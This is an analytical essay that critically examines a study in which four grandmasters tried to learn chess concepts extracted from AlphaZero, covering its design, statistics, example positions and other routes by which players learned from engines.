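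But two players who judged the same pair also disagreed often, choosing the same explanation only 63% of the time. With that much disagreement, even a score that always ranked the more popular explanation higher would match at most about 75% of the choices. On pairs where all the players agreed, they chose the higher-scoring explanation 77.5% of the time, though there were only 71 such choices. An automatic test can therefore capture part of what strong players find convincing, but nobody tested whether the players could use the ideas afterwards.

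## The grandmaster study: design, scores and what they can show

Schut and colleagues tested 13 of the surviving concepts on four grandmasters. The players attempted puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. All four solved a larger share of the new puzzles than of the first ones. The researchers take this as a sign that top players can learn concepts from AlphaZero, but the study is small and other explanations also fit the scores.

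### The players

The journal article does not name the players, but a Lichess blog post about the preprint identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik is the former world champion who had already assessed AlphaZero's games for the first study. Hou won the women's world championship four times between 2010 and 2016. Vachier-Lagrave won the 2021 world championship in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Gukesh was 17 when the preprint appeared in October 2023, and he became world champion in December 2024, a few months before the journal article came out.

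In 2025, Schut and colleagues described all four as "former or current world chess champions". That is true only if the women's and blitz titles count, and none was the reigning classical champion when they solved the puzzles. Gukesh now holds the classical title, but according to IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026), he lost the twelfth game of his title defence on 8 December 2026, leaving his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, half a point from victory.

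The individual scores are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which belong to Kramnik, who knew AlphaZero's play before he started.

### Two tests and an hour of study

Each player worked at home through three phases:

1. The player had two hours to solve a set of puzzles, giving a move and the reasoning behind it for each.
2. The player had one hour to study AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles. These consisted of the main line and a few relevant variations from the search, with no explanation in words.
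3. The player had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts.

Three of the players worked on three concepts each and the fourth worked on four, with four puzzles per concept in each test. Players had ten minutes per puzzle in a test of 12 and seven and a half in a test of 16. In the study phase, they had at most five minutes per solution. The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player counts the phase 1 puzzles twice, because phase 2 used them again, so each player saw only 24 to 32 different positions.

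Chess coaches also often set several puzzles on one theme, but they usually name the theme. Schut and colleagues never told the players which puzzles belonged together. There are 5,775 ways to sort 12 puzzles into three groups of four, so unless the order revealed the groups, a player would have struggled to tell which positions shared a concept. A player might still absorb an idea without sorting the puzzles, as people often do with patterns they can't name.

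No two players studied the same concept. The researchers couldn't know in advance which concepts people would be able to learn, so they chose to try many. But when a player failed to improve on a concept, there was no second player to compare with to see whether the concept or the player was the problem.

### How the researchers chose and marked the puzzles

The puzzles were prototypes of concepts that had passed the tests for teachability and novelty, so AlphaZero probably did not choose its moves arbitrarily. But another move might be just as good, because AlphaZero's line only had to beat a clearly inferior line.

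A player who found AlphaZero's move but gave the wrong reason for it got no credit. This matters because a grandmaster usually considers only a few moves in a position and could often pick the right one by luck.

Strict marking also makes the score depend on how players explain their moves. A player who found the right move in phase 1 but wrote only a brief comment might have got no credit. After an hour with AlphaZero's lines, the same player would know better what a full answer looks like and might write down more variations. Part of the improvement could then come from better explanations of moves the player would have found anyway. Scoring the moves alone would show how much this matters.

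### The scores

The preprint gives each player's results as percentages, and the journal article gives the number of puzzles solved. The last row of the table adds up the players' results.

| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
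| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The fourth player's phase 3 score differs slightly between the preprint and the article. It is 44%, or 7 out of 16, in the preprint, but 7 out of 15 in the article's table. The article also lists an improvement of 6 points, which is correct only if the score was out of 16. Perhaps the player left one puzzle unanswered and the researchers counted it in one place but not the other.

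Even in phase 3, the players missed more than half the puzzles. Their scores had moved closer together, from 0–38% to 42–58%, and the gains of the two players who started lowest did not track their starting scores. The player who had solved nothing gained most. Chance would partly predict this, since a very low first score usually includes some bad luck, but one player's bad luck can't explain why all four improved.

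### Whether chance could explain the gain

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the hour of study had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In this study, the p-value depends heavily on whether one counts answers, concepts or players.

| What the test counts | Result | p-value (two-sided) |
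|---|---|---|
| Answers (Fisher's exact test) | 13 of 52 solved, then 24 of 51 | 0.024 |
| Concepts (sign test) | 8 improved, 2 got worse, 3 unchanged | 0.11 |
| Players (sign test) | 4 improved, 0 got worse | 0.125 |

Fisher's exact test compares two proportions and treats all 103 answers as independent, but they came from only four people in eight sittings. A player who was tired during the first test would have done worse on every puzzle in it, so the answers contain less information than 103 independent observations would, and the p-value of 0.024 is probably too low. The sign test avoids this problem by counting each player once. But with four players it could never produce a significant result, because even four improvements out of four have a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

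The design allows a better test, because the researchers randomly divided each concept's puzzles between the two phases. If the hour of study changed nothing, a player would have solved the same puzzles in either phase, and only chance could have put more of them in phase 3. Reshuffling the puzzles within each concept would show how often chance produces a gain this large. An exact answer requires the result for every puzzle, which the researchers keep private. Still, the players' totals imply a p-value of roughly 0.05 at most, and a lower one if some concepts were much harder than others. An uneven division of easy and hard puzzles could therefore explain the overall gain, but this is not very likely.

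Chance alone is quite likely to produce an improvement on any single concept. On average, the players solved about three of a concept's eight puzzles over the two tests. If a player was always going to solve exactly three, a random division of the puzzles would put most of those three in phase 3 half the time. Schut and colleagues conclude that people could learn most of the concepts because scores improved on eight of the 13, but several of those improvements could easily have come from the random division.

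The same applies to the concept discussed most fully in the paper, on which a player went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. If the player would have solved those two puzzles in either phase, the chance that both were among the four in phase 3 is 21%, since 6 of the 28 possible pairs from the eight puzzles are in that phase.

Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is right, since 11 more solved puzzles over 13 concepts makes 0.85. But the standard error can't be right if they calculated it in the usual way from the changes in the 13 concepts.

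The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight positive, three zero and two negative. They vary least if five concepts improved by 2, three improved by 1 and two fell by 1. The squares of these changes add up to 25, so the standard error is

√[(25 − 11²/13) / (12 × 13)] ≈ 0.32

Any other set of changes that fits the reported results gives a larger standard error. With a standard error of 0.32, the improvement is about 2.7 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.02. With 0.12, the improvement would be seven standard errors, which would almost rule out chance. If the changes were uneven enough to push the standard error above 0.39, the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

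The result also depends heavily on Grandmaster 1, who accounts for 5 of the 11 additional puzzles solved. Without that player, the others went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles (33%) to 19 of 39 (49%), and Fisher's test gives a p-value of nearly 0.2. There is no good reason to leave the player out, but a result that changes so much when one person is removed needs to be tested with more players.

### Practice, expectations and AlphaZero's style

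Even if the improvement is real, the study can't show what caused it, because it had no control group that took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. The players might have improved because they had got used to the format or had learned to divide two hours among a dozen difficult positions. Such practice effects are probably smaller for grandmasters, who have spent their lives analysing chess, than for amateurs. But even grandmasters rarely work on puzzles whose answers are slow, strategic moves chosen by a program.

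The players could also have learned what kind of answer to expect. They got three out of four puzzles wrong in phase 1, and phase 2 showed them AlphaZero's often surprising alternatives. A hypothetical player might solve 3 of 12 puzzles outright and hesitate on 5 others between a natural move and an odd one, where AlphaZero's answer is the odd one. Choosing the natural move each time would give a score of 3. After learning that the odd move is usually right in this test, the player could score 8 without understanding chess any better.

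Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for moves that aren't obvious, so the study phase was less likely to change their habits. That seems only partly convincing. Strong players do consider strange moves, but the study phase had just taught them that such moves were often right, which they wouldn't know in a game. The strict marking is a better defence, because a player who picked the odd move only out of suspicion would also have to give a correct reason for it. However, reasons for a move are easier to find once a player believes it works.

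Alternatively, the players may have learned something real about chess that was more general than the concepts. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A player could notice both habits after seeing a dozen of its solutions and use them on new puzzles of almost any kind. Learning these habits from a machine might be useful, but it would not show that the concept vectors corresponded to separate ideas that people could learn, or that the puzzles taught more than an equal number of random positions from AlphaZero's games would have.

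The experiment with student networks controlled for this by training a second student on random positions, but the human study had no equivalent control. Phase 3 also did not include puzzles on concepts the player had not studied. Such puzzles would have shown whether players improved only on the concepts they had studied.

The blogger on Lichess, who suspects that grandmasters miss AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well, is "unsure how much actual learning of the concepts occurred". AlphaZero's solutions might instead have helped by showing the players which lines deserve more of their limited time. This is hard to separate from learning a concept, because deciding where to look is one of the main uses of a concept in chess. Researchers could distinguish the two by showing players the critical line and asking them to judge the final position. Someone whose only weakness was calculation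 should judge it correctly, while someone who lacked the idea might still prefer the wrong side.

As with the student networks, the random split could have put nearly identical positions from one game into both tests, and a player could then have remembered AlphaZero's solution. The researchers have published the puzzles, so others can check for such pairs.

### Agreement with AlphaZero and good chess

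The study counts an answer as correct if it matches AlphaZero's. This is usually a sensible standard, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. But if a position has two equally good moves, a player who chooses the one AlphaZero didn't gets no credit. If the player then learned which of the two AlphaZero tends to prefer, their score would rise even though their chess hadn't improved. The Ruy Lopez example shows how strongly a network can prefer one of two moves that strong players consider equal.

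A yes-or-no mark also discards information. A player who first makes a serious mistake and later finds a nearly perfect move that isn't AlphaZero's gets zero both times. A more informative score would measure how much worse each human move is than the best move, as judged by a strong engine. This would show whether the players' choices became better or only more like AlphaZero's. The engine should be one other than AlphaZero, since AlphaZero may overrate the plans it prefers.

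Better choices in these positions would not necessarily lead to better tournament results. The puzzles come from AlphaZero's games, and some may involve positions that people seldom reach. A grandmaster could also understand one of AlphaZero's plans completely and still be right to avoid it because of the risk of human error, for instance if it requires ten accurate moves in a row and the natural alternative requires two.

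### What the researchers claim

Schut and colleagues are fairly careful about the scores. They write that the result "should only be seen as a proof of concept" and that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They add that performance may have been affected by differences in puzzle difficulty, differences in how teachable the concepts are, and overthinking by the players. This caution fits poorly with their statement that the improvement per concept is statistically significant, and with their unqualified claim in the journal article's abstract that they taught the new concepts to the grandmasters.

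They could fairly add that the design made learning difficult. The players had one hour, with no verbal explanations or labels, and couldn't find out why AlphaZero rejected their own ideas. This teaching would probably miss concepts that a good coach could explain. The players were also already among the best in the world, so they had less left to learn than most players, and lucky guesses earned no credit. A gain of 22 percentage points under these conditions is more impressive than the same gain after weeks of lessons.

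The scores are moderately good evidence that studying AlphaZero's lines for an hour helps very strong players find its moves in similar positions. They are much weaker evidence that the players learned the concepts the method had extracted, because the design doesn't separate learning those concepts from forming a general impression of how AlphaZero plays.

### A study that could separate the explanations

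A better study could keep the three phases but change the positions in the last one. Each player would study AlphaZero's solutions for a few concepts chosen at random from a larger set. The final test would mix new puzzles on those concepts, puzzles on concepts the player had not studied, and ordinary positions in which the natural move is best. The explanations imply different changes in scores from the first test to the last.

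| What the players learned | Studied concepts | Other AlphaZero concepts | Natural move is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The particular concepts | Better | No change | No change |
| AlphaZero's general style | Better | Better | No change or worse |
| To distrust the natural move | Better | Better | Worse |
| How to handle the test | Better | Better | Better |

Several of these would probably happen at once. The effect of the concepts would be the gain on the studied concepts minus the gain on the others. Whoever marks the answers should not know which phase or concept a puzzle belongs to, because they might judge a player's reasoning too generously. Several players should also study each concept, so that low scores on a difficult concept aren't blamed on a weak player. Another test a few weeks later would show whether the players had kept what they learned.

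Such a study would have to be much larger. Suppose half of the 22-point gain came from the particular concepts, so that after the study phase players would solve 47% of puzzles on studied concepts and 36% of those on others. A standard formula gives the number of answers n of each kind needed to detect this gap at the 5% level in four studies out of five:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.47 × 0.53 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 0.11² ≈ 310

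If each player solved six puzzles of each kind in the final test, the study would need about 52 players. That rules out using only world champions, unless they agreed to many more sessions. Ordinary grandmasters would be easier to recruit. Schut and colleagues chose the very best players because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn concepts just beyond it, and they warn that other players may need a different kind of teaching. But a concept that is new to Kramnik should be new to most other grandmasters too, and it would also be useful to find out if a few dozen of them couldn't learn it from examples.

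The researchers suggest giving players unlimited time and letting them play their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. A player who thinks a natural attack should work could then find out why it fails, which a printed solution may not show. This would probably teach more, but it would also give players more practice, so a control group would need to spend the same amount of time on positions unrelated to the concepts.

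Outsiders can't repeat the whole experiment because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the researchers withhold the players' individual answers for privacy. But the puzzles are public, so other researchers could give them to grandmasters who have never seen AlphaZero's solutions, to measure how hard each puzzle is for an untaught player. They could also test players twice without the hour of study in between, to measure how much players improve through practice alone.

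## The positions the grandmasters studied

In most of the examples Schut and colleagues discuss, AlphaZero trades something coaches teach players to value, such as an attack, a pawn or the shelter around a king, for a benefit that is harder to see.

A grandmaster can miss such a move because it depends on an idea that no player has. The idea may also be familiar but arise in a position where players would not think of using it. Or the player may think of the idea and reject it because the moves that justify it are too hard to calculate.

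*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) measures how counter-intuitive a move is by comparing an engine's evaluations after a shallow search, which stands in for intuition, and after a deep one. This gives a partial test of how much of a move's strength comes from calculation. If the move looks bad after the shallow search and good only after the deep one, a player probably has to calculate to find it. With AlphaZero, researchers can also look at the prior, the probabilities the network assigns to moves before any search. If the surprising move already ranks first, the network has learned something general about such positions, and this would be the best evidence that the move reflects an idea. The network learned it from the results of earlier searches, much as a grandmaster's intuition comes partly from lines worked out in the past.

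### Retreating from an attack

In one position, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king on f8. Most players would keep up the attack with the capture Rxh5. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the first rank with Qc1, then regroups its pieces on the queenside. This eases the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to prepare, but Schut and colleagues say AlphaZero's plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

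Switching play from one side of the board to the other is a familiar technique, because defenders gathered around their king may be slow to reach the other wing. Players normally switch when an attack has stalled, but here White's attack seems about to break through, so Qc1 looks like a known idea used where people would not look for it. Before giving up such a promising attack, a player has to calculate that Rxh5 leads nowhere. The queenside plan is too long for anyone to calculate fully, so choosing it also requires judging where White's pieces will be most useful.

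### One pawn move and a queen sacrifice

The next two positions come from the concept on which one player's score rose from zero to two out of four puzzles. In the first, the grandmaster played 9.Be3 for White, which brings out a bishop and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead. If Black attacks the bishop with the pawn move 9...h6, the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

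The resulting position is the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. AlphaZero has in effect given Black a free move, but the move harms Black's position. The table follows the main line and shows White's material balance in textbook points, counted from zero at the start of the line.

| Move | What happens | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10...O-O | Black castles, and the king goes to g8 | 0 |
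| 11.Nxd4 exd4 | The players exchange knights | 0 |
| 12.Qxd4 | White's queen takes a pawn | +1 |
| 12...Ng4 | Black's knight moves out of the way of the bishop on g7, which now attacks the queen | +1 |
| 13.hxg4 | White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight | +4 |
| 13...Bxd4 | Black's bishop takes the queen | −5 |
| 14.Bxd4 | White takes the bishop | −2 |

White has given up the queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn. Queen sacrifices usually lead to checkmate or win material back within a few moves. After this one, White continues developing pieces, and Schut and colleagues judge that White is better. The same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn were on h7.

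The moves suggest why one pawn matters so much. White's bishop on d4 has a clear diagonal to h8, the corner beside Black's king. White's capture on g4 also moved a pawn off the h-file, making it easier for a rook to attack along that file. Black's king on g8 protects a pawn on h7 but not one on h6.

The blogger on Lichess gives another reason for 9.Bg5. After 9.Be3, Black can play 9...Nxf3+ 10.Qxf3 Nh5 and then ...f5, with a good position. Playing ...f5 is less effective when Black's h-pawn is on h6, probably because neither the f-pawn nor the h-pawn then protects g6. So 9.Bg5 can be useful even if the queen sacrifice never happens.

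Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness is an old idea, and suggest that what AlphaZero's calculations add to it may be new. The blogger's view that grandmasters miss such moves through weaker calculation seems largely right for this position, since the sacrifice is complete only eleven plies after the puzzle begins. But a player could calculate all eleven and still reject the line because it loses the queen, without recognising that White is better at the end. Showing grandmasters the final position twice, once with the pawn on h6 and once on h7, would test that judgement separately from calculation.

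### Opening lines beside one's own king

In the second position, White's king is on b1 and AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet move with no immediate threat. In one continuation, Black puts both rooks on the h-file (21...Rh7 and 22...Rdh8), while White advances a pawn to h5 and plays 23.Rh3. Black takes the pawn with 23...gxh5, and White pushes another pawn with 24.g5. Black's knights then go to g4 and f8, with White playing 25.Rf1 in between. White's moves prepare 26.b4, which advances a pawn that was sheltering the king and lets Black take it with check.

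After 26...Qxb4+ White's king moves to a1, and Black's queen retreats to a5. White gives up another pawn with 28.f5 exf5, moves the queen to b2 and, once a black knight has gone to e6, sacrifices a knight with 30.Nxd5 cxd5. This clears White's third rank, so the rook that went to h3 on move 23 can move to a3 and drive Black's queen back to c7. White's bishop then captures on a6. Over the whole line, White gives up a knight and three pawns, apparently for two pawns, and is still better.

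The grandmaster missed 21.Qd2 but could explain it after seeing the solution. The move keeps a black knight out of e4, protects f4 and puts the queen on a better square in case White plays b4 later. The grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural".

Players often sacrifice pawns to open lines, but rarely next to their own king, so this is another known idea in an unusual place. It also depends on accurate calculation, though habit may matter just as much. A player who dismisses b4 at once because it exposes the king will never calculate far enough to see that it works, whereas AlphaZero's search can return to a move that at first looked unlikely.

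Schut and colleagues say that both puzzles begin with a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the player solved two new puzzles on the concept, with 24.Bb3 for White and 22...Bc6 for Black. Both are quiet moves that reposition a bishop, which fits the first part of the description, but such moves are common in grandmaster chess, and a player could find one without planning a sacrifice. The player's reasons are better evidence of learning than the moves, and an answer needed a correct reason to be marked correct.

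### When space is worth a pawn

Another player did not learn a concept that is easier to describe. In the concept's examples, AlphaZero values space and active pieces more than a pawn. The answer to one puzzle is 33.g4. The player missed the answer to a later one, 18.a4, even after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

Any grandmaster knows that space and activity can be worth a pawn. AlphaZero was also well known for making such sacrifices. An interview in MIT Technology Review describes a game in which it gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth, while Stockfish evaluated its own position as winning. In *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan had pointed out that AlphaZero often advanced pawns at the edge of the board, with moves such as a4 and h4. A reader of that book might have considered 18.a4 for that reason alone.

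The difficulty is probably judging when the sacrifice is good. A player who knows that "space can be worth a pawn" still doesn't know how much space is enough, or which positions will let the pieces use it. A puzzle set of only successful examples doesn't show where a similar sacrifice would fail. A coach might show two nearly identical positions, one where giving up the pawn works and one where it doesn't, and ask the player to find the difference. The queen sacrifice already comes with such a pair, because moving Black's pawn from h6 to h7 changes whether the sacrifice works.

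The final test had only four puzzles, so the player may also just have been unlucky. Still, a simple description did not go with successful learning, since the player who improved from 0 to 2 had studied a concept whose common thread the researchers found hard to identify.

### A forced draw and an uninformative puzzle

In another puzzle, AlphaZero plays 58...g4, which forces a draw. One of the grandmasters thought that this was the wrong choice in practice. AlphaZero's move could be correct and the objection still sound, because the value of playing on depends on the opponent. As an invented example, suppose Black can either force a draw, worth 0, or continue with these chances:

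| Opponent | Black wins | Draw | Black loses | Value of playing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as AlphaZero | 5% | 85% | 10% | −0.05 |
| A tired grandmaster | 30% | 55% | 15% | +0.15 |

AlphaZero should take the draw, since its training prepared it for an opponent like itself. A player facing the tired grandmaster should play on. If anything, that player is using knowledge of human opponents that AlphaZero had no chance to acquire, so the disagreement doesn't show that the player lacks an idea. Learning to give AlphaZero's answer would raise the player's score in the study but might make the player less successful in tournaments.

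A player learns little or nothing about any concept from the puzzle with the answer 65.Rd1. It was included because the researchers filtered whole concepts for teachability and novelty, not individual positions. A position can fit the concept vector even if the idea isn't visible on the board or the first move isn't the only good one.

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* requires each puzzle to have a unique solution. The same requirement would have removed any of the grandmasters' puzzles with several equally good answers, though a unique move can also be trivial. Each player saw only four solutions per concept, so a single puzzle that taught nothing would take away a quarter of the teaching material.

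### Differences in priorities

Schut and colleagues suggest two reasons why AlphaZero's choices differ from grandmasters' choices. First, people have prior beliefs about which concepts matter in a given kind of position and how they can be combined. These beliefs save time by letting a player ignore most moves, but some of the ignored moves are good. AlphaZero formed its own associations between positions and concepts, and it can combine familiar concepts in ways that people don't expect. The move b4, for example, conflicts with two common principles, keeping one's material and protecting one's king.

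The second reason is that AlphaZero and people play for different purposes. AlphaZero trained only to get the best result, while a tournament player also tries to exploit the opponent's weaknesses and has to manage limited time. Self-play gave AlphaZero the same number of simulations for every move, so training did not reward it for choosing positions that are easy to play.

Both explanations are plausible, and 58...g4 is a direct example of the second. The first is easy to overstate, because AlphaZero does give weight to material and king safety. The regression on its value estimates produced nearly textbook piece values and a growing weight for king safety.

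The queen sacrifice is consistent with this. The same exchange loses when Black's pawn is on h7, so AlphaZero doesn't generally consider a knight, a bishop and a pawn worth a queen. Playing b4 doesn't mean that it ignores its king, either. Kramnik had observed that later versions of AlphaZero were better at predicting which attacks would succeed, and a player with that skill can expose the king when the opponent can't take advantage. AlphaZero seems to hold roughly the same general principles as strong players but is better at spotting the exceptions.

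### How new the ideas are

The grandmasters praised the positions in comments such as "clever", "very interesting" and "something new", and one described a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Most of this praise is about how attractive or difficult the moves are, and a player can admire a move and find it hard while recognising every idea behind it. Only "something new" is direct evidence of novelty, and it could refer to the move rather than the concept.

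Opinions of this kind also vary between experts. In *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025), three chess experts, including Sadler, reviewed a booklet of puzzles composed by AI and rarely agreed on which were the most compelling. Beauty is more subjective than novelty, but a second opinion would be useful for novelty too. No two grandmasters in the AlphaZero study worked on the same concept, so we can't tell whether an idea new to one player was already familiar to another.

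Some of the themes had been public for years. MIT Technology Review had reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and later a co-author of the grandmaster study, described AlphaZero sacrificing a bishop and queen for a positional advantage. In another game, it moved its queen to the corner of the board. Hassabis called this "chess from another dimension". Long-term queen sacrifices and odd queen retreats were therefore no longer new in themselves when the grandmasters began the puzzles.

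Schut and colleagues accept that the elements of the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 are known individually, but say their combination in these positions surprised the player. They consider this a hint of knowledge that only machines have. It can count under their definition, which includes new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge. But none of the examples is convincing as a new idea in the ordinary sense, because each can be explained with ideas that a strong player already has, once the moves are on the board.

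Learning to consider b4 in the right positions would still be useful, because much of a grandmaster's skill is knowing when a familiar idea applies. But to show that AlphaZero had taught this, a player would have to recognise the right positions reliably and leave the pawn alone in the wrong ones, and two correct answers out of four are too few to establish that.

### Ideas without names

None of the concepts has a name, so the researchers described them in their own words. They describe the concept behind Qc1 roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and the one behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. They warn that such labels oversimplify. Both labels would fit many ordinary games, so a player who heard only the label would have little idea which positions AlphaZero's network groups together.

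The concept may be too complicated for a short description, or chess may lack a word for it. There may also be no single idea to name, since a vector can mix several considerations or include an accidental detail. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common or what makes them one distinct concept. This is a more serious problem than a missing name, because people can recognise many things they can't name, but only if the examples have something recognisable in common.

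People have knowledge that they can't put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Shevchenko (2025), in *Tacit Knowledge*, applies the term to chess programs and sees a shift from the explicit, formalised knowledge of Deep Blue, IBM's program of the 1990s, to the opaque knowledge in AlphaZero. Teaching by example is a sensible way to pass on such knowledge, and language models may provide another. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) describes Queen, a system that reads a Leela network and writes out a move and the reasons for it, but it has to use words that people already know.

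Whether a player has understood an idea shown only through examples depends partly on what counts as understanding. Stuart writes in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* that philosophers have mostly discussed understanding that comes from a good explanation, but that opaque AI systems also seem able to produce new understanding. If being able to use an idea is enough, a player who reliably found the right move in new positions would understand the concept even if they could not define it.

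The grandmaster who explained 21.Qd2 in words clearly understood that move. Understanding the concept also requires seeing what connects it with 9.Bg5, and a player can explain each solution perfectly well without seeing the connection.

A sorting task could test this directly. Researchers could show a player eight solved positions, four from each of two concepts, and ask the player to sort them into two groups of four. Only one of the 35 possible groupings is correct, so a guess would succeed about 3% of the time. The positions should come from similar openings and stages of the game, so that the player couldn't sort them by appearance. If grandmasters could do this for several pairs of concepts, they would have recognised what the network groups together, even if they couldn't name it. If they couldn't, but still solved more puzzles after studying the solutions, they had probably learned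 something about AlphaZero's general style or absorbed the ideas unconsciously.

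## Other ways people have learned from game-playing machines

People had learned from AlphaZero's games before anyone extracted a concept from its network. Schut and colleagues object that people who learn this way see the program through ideas they already have, which limits what they can find. But extraction requires the network and its search trees, which only DeepMind has, while anyone can study published games or use a laptop to analyze any position with a strong engine. Thousands of players have used these more accessible methods, so there is more evidence about their effects than four grandmasters can provide.

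### Annotated games

Sadler and Regan (2019) wrote *Game Changer* to explain AlphaZero's play to professionals and club players. DeepMind gave them access to unpublished games, more than two thousand according to Simon & Schuster, the book's distributor. They grouped their findings under seven themes: outposts, piece activity, advancing the rook's pawn, play on squares of one colour, sacrifices for long-term gains, castling on opposite sides, and defence.

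AlphaZero often pushes a rook's pawn (the pawn on the a-file or h-file) up the board until it stands close to the enemy king, where it takes away squares and supports an attack. Players used to be wary of this. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) summarises the older advice that the centre matters most and that early pawn moves at the edge are slow and can weaken a player's own position.

The book explains the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, whereas the grandmasters in the study had only the moves. In one game AlphaZero, playing Black, has a pawn on a3, deep in White's half of the board. Sadler considered the pawn one of Black's strongest assets and expected AlphaZero to trade a bishop for White's knight on d4. Instead, AlphaZero lets the knight take the pawn and uses the time to push another pawn to g3, where it helps shut White's king in the corner. Sadler names the idea (giving up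 material to make the opponent's pieces less active), marks the move where it begins, and analyses a natural alternative for White at move 40. One grandmaster in the study failed to learn a concept that involved much the same trade, a pawn for space and activity.

For one position, Sadler and Regan also show what AlphaZero was considering after searching just 64 nodes, the positions in its search tree. These were the four moves with the highest priors:

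| Move | Prior | Expected score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 30.Bd3 | 29.8% | 60.1% |
| 30.Bf3 | 18.8% | 64.5% |
| 30.c6 | 16.2% | 77.3% |
| 30.d5 | 10.2% | 87.1% |

The network's first guess was the bishop move to d3, but the search had already found that the pawn move to d5 had much better prospects. A reader who would have played 30.Bd3 learns that AlphaZero considered it and how much worse it looked. The numbers don't show why it is worse, so the reader still depends on Sadler to explain that.

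That dependence is the method's weakness. Sadler and Regan write that AlphaZero could not yet explain what it had learned, so every explanation in the book is a strong player's interpretation of the moves. An interpretation may give a good reason for a move without identifying what the network responds to. This hardly matters to someone who wants to play better, if the reason also works in other positions, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the network contains.

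A well-read annotator can also connect AlphaZero's play to a particular human game, which the novelty score of Schut and colleagues can't do. Sadler compares AlphaZero's style with a game that Magnus Carlsen, later world champion, won against Vasily Ivanchuk in 2007. Carlsen pushed his h-pawn to h5 and moved his queen to g5 to attack the dark squares around Black's king. When Black defended with 22...h6, Carlsen retreated with 23.Qc1. This pinned a black knight on c6 to the queen behind it, and Carlsen won a piece three moves later.

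AlphaZero made the same retreat, Qc1, in one of the grandmaster study's examples. Carlsen's move had a quick tactical point, while AlphaZero's switch to the queenside was slow. Still, a leading player had switched sides of the board in this way ten years before AlphaZero. An easy check on any concept that passes the novelty test would therefore be to ask a few strong players whether they recall a human game that contains it.

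### From AlphaZero's games to human play

Anicker writes that grandmasters adopted the advance of the edge pawns almost immediately and that it is now common in elite chess, but makes this remark in a note and gives no count of games. Carlsen's game shows that a count is needed and that it should start well before 2017, because some strong players were already pushing the h-pawn. Part of the later rise might have happened anyway.

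Carlsen is also the best-known case of a player who credits AlphaZero. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) quotes him in June 2019 calling the program his hero and saying he had become "a very different player in terms of style". Between July 2018 and October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83. He gave up material for lasting advantages more often than before.

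Bilalić and colleagues measured the quality of his moves by comparing them with a strong engine's. His play in 2018 and 2019 was among his best, but not quite as good as in 2012 and 2013, before AlphaZero existed. So AlphaZero may have changed which good moves he preferred without making his moves better on average. Or he may have been choosing harder positions and playing them about as accurately as he used to play easier ones, an improvement this measure would miss.

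Even where a player's style did change, AlphaZero's influence is hard to isolate. According to Bilalić and colleagues, DeepMind released ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later, and the book *Game Changer* followed in January 2019. But Leela Chess Zero had become available in 2018, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. Leela learned by AlphaZero's method and probably favours many of the same moves. Someone who pushed the h-pawn in 2019 could have got the idea from AlphaZero's games, the book, Leela, or Carlsen, whom other players had good reason to copy.

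The best chance of separating these influences comes from the fact that players could never consult AlphaZero itself, so its ideas could spread only through DeepMind's publications and the book. Researchers could compare two sets of moves that Leela recommends equally strongly, one that appears in AlphaZero's published games and one that doesn't, to see whether the first spread faster. If both spread at the same rate, the engines on players' own computers were probably the main source.

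### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. Human play before and after the arrival of strong programs is easier to compare in Go than in chess, because no program had been good enough to teach the top professionals until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

Move 37 of the second game became the symbol of that match. AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players normally prefer the third and fourth lines. A single move like this can make players doubt the rules they have, even though they can't learn from it a rule for when to play it. Lee said afterwards that he had wondered whether the moves he knew were right, and that AlphaGo "made me realize that I must study Go more".

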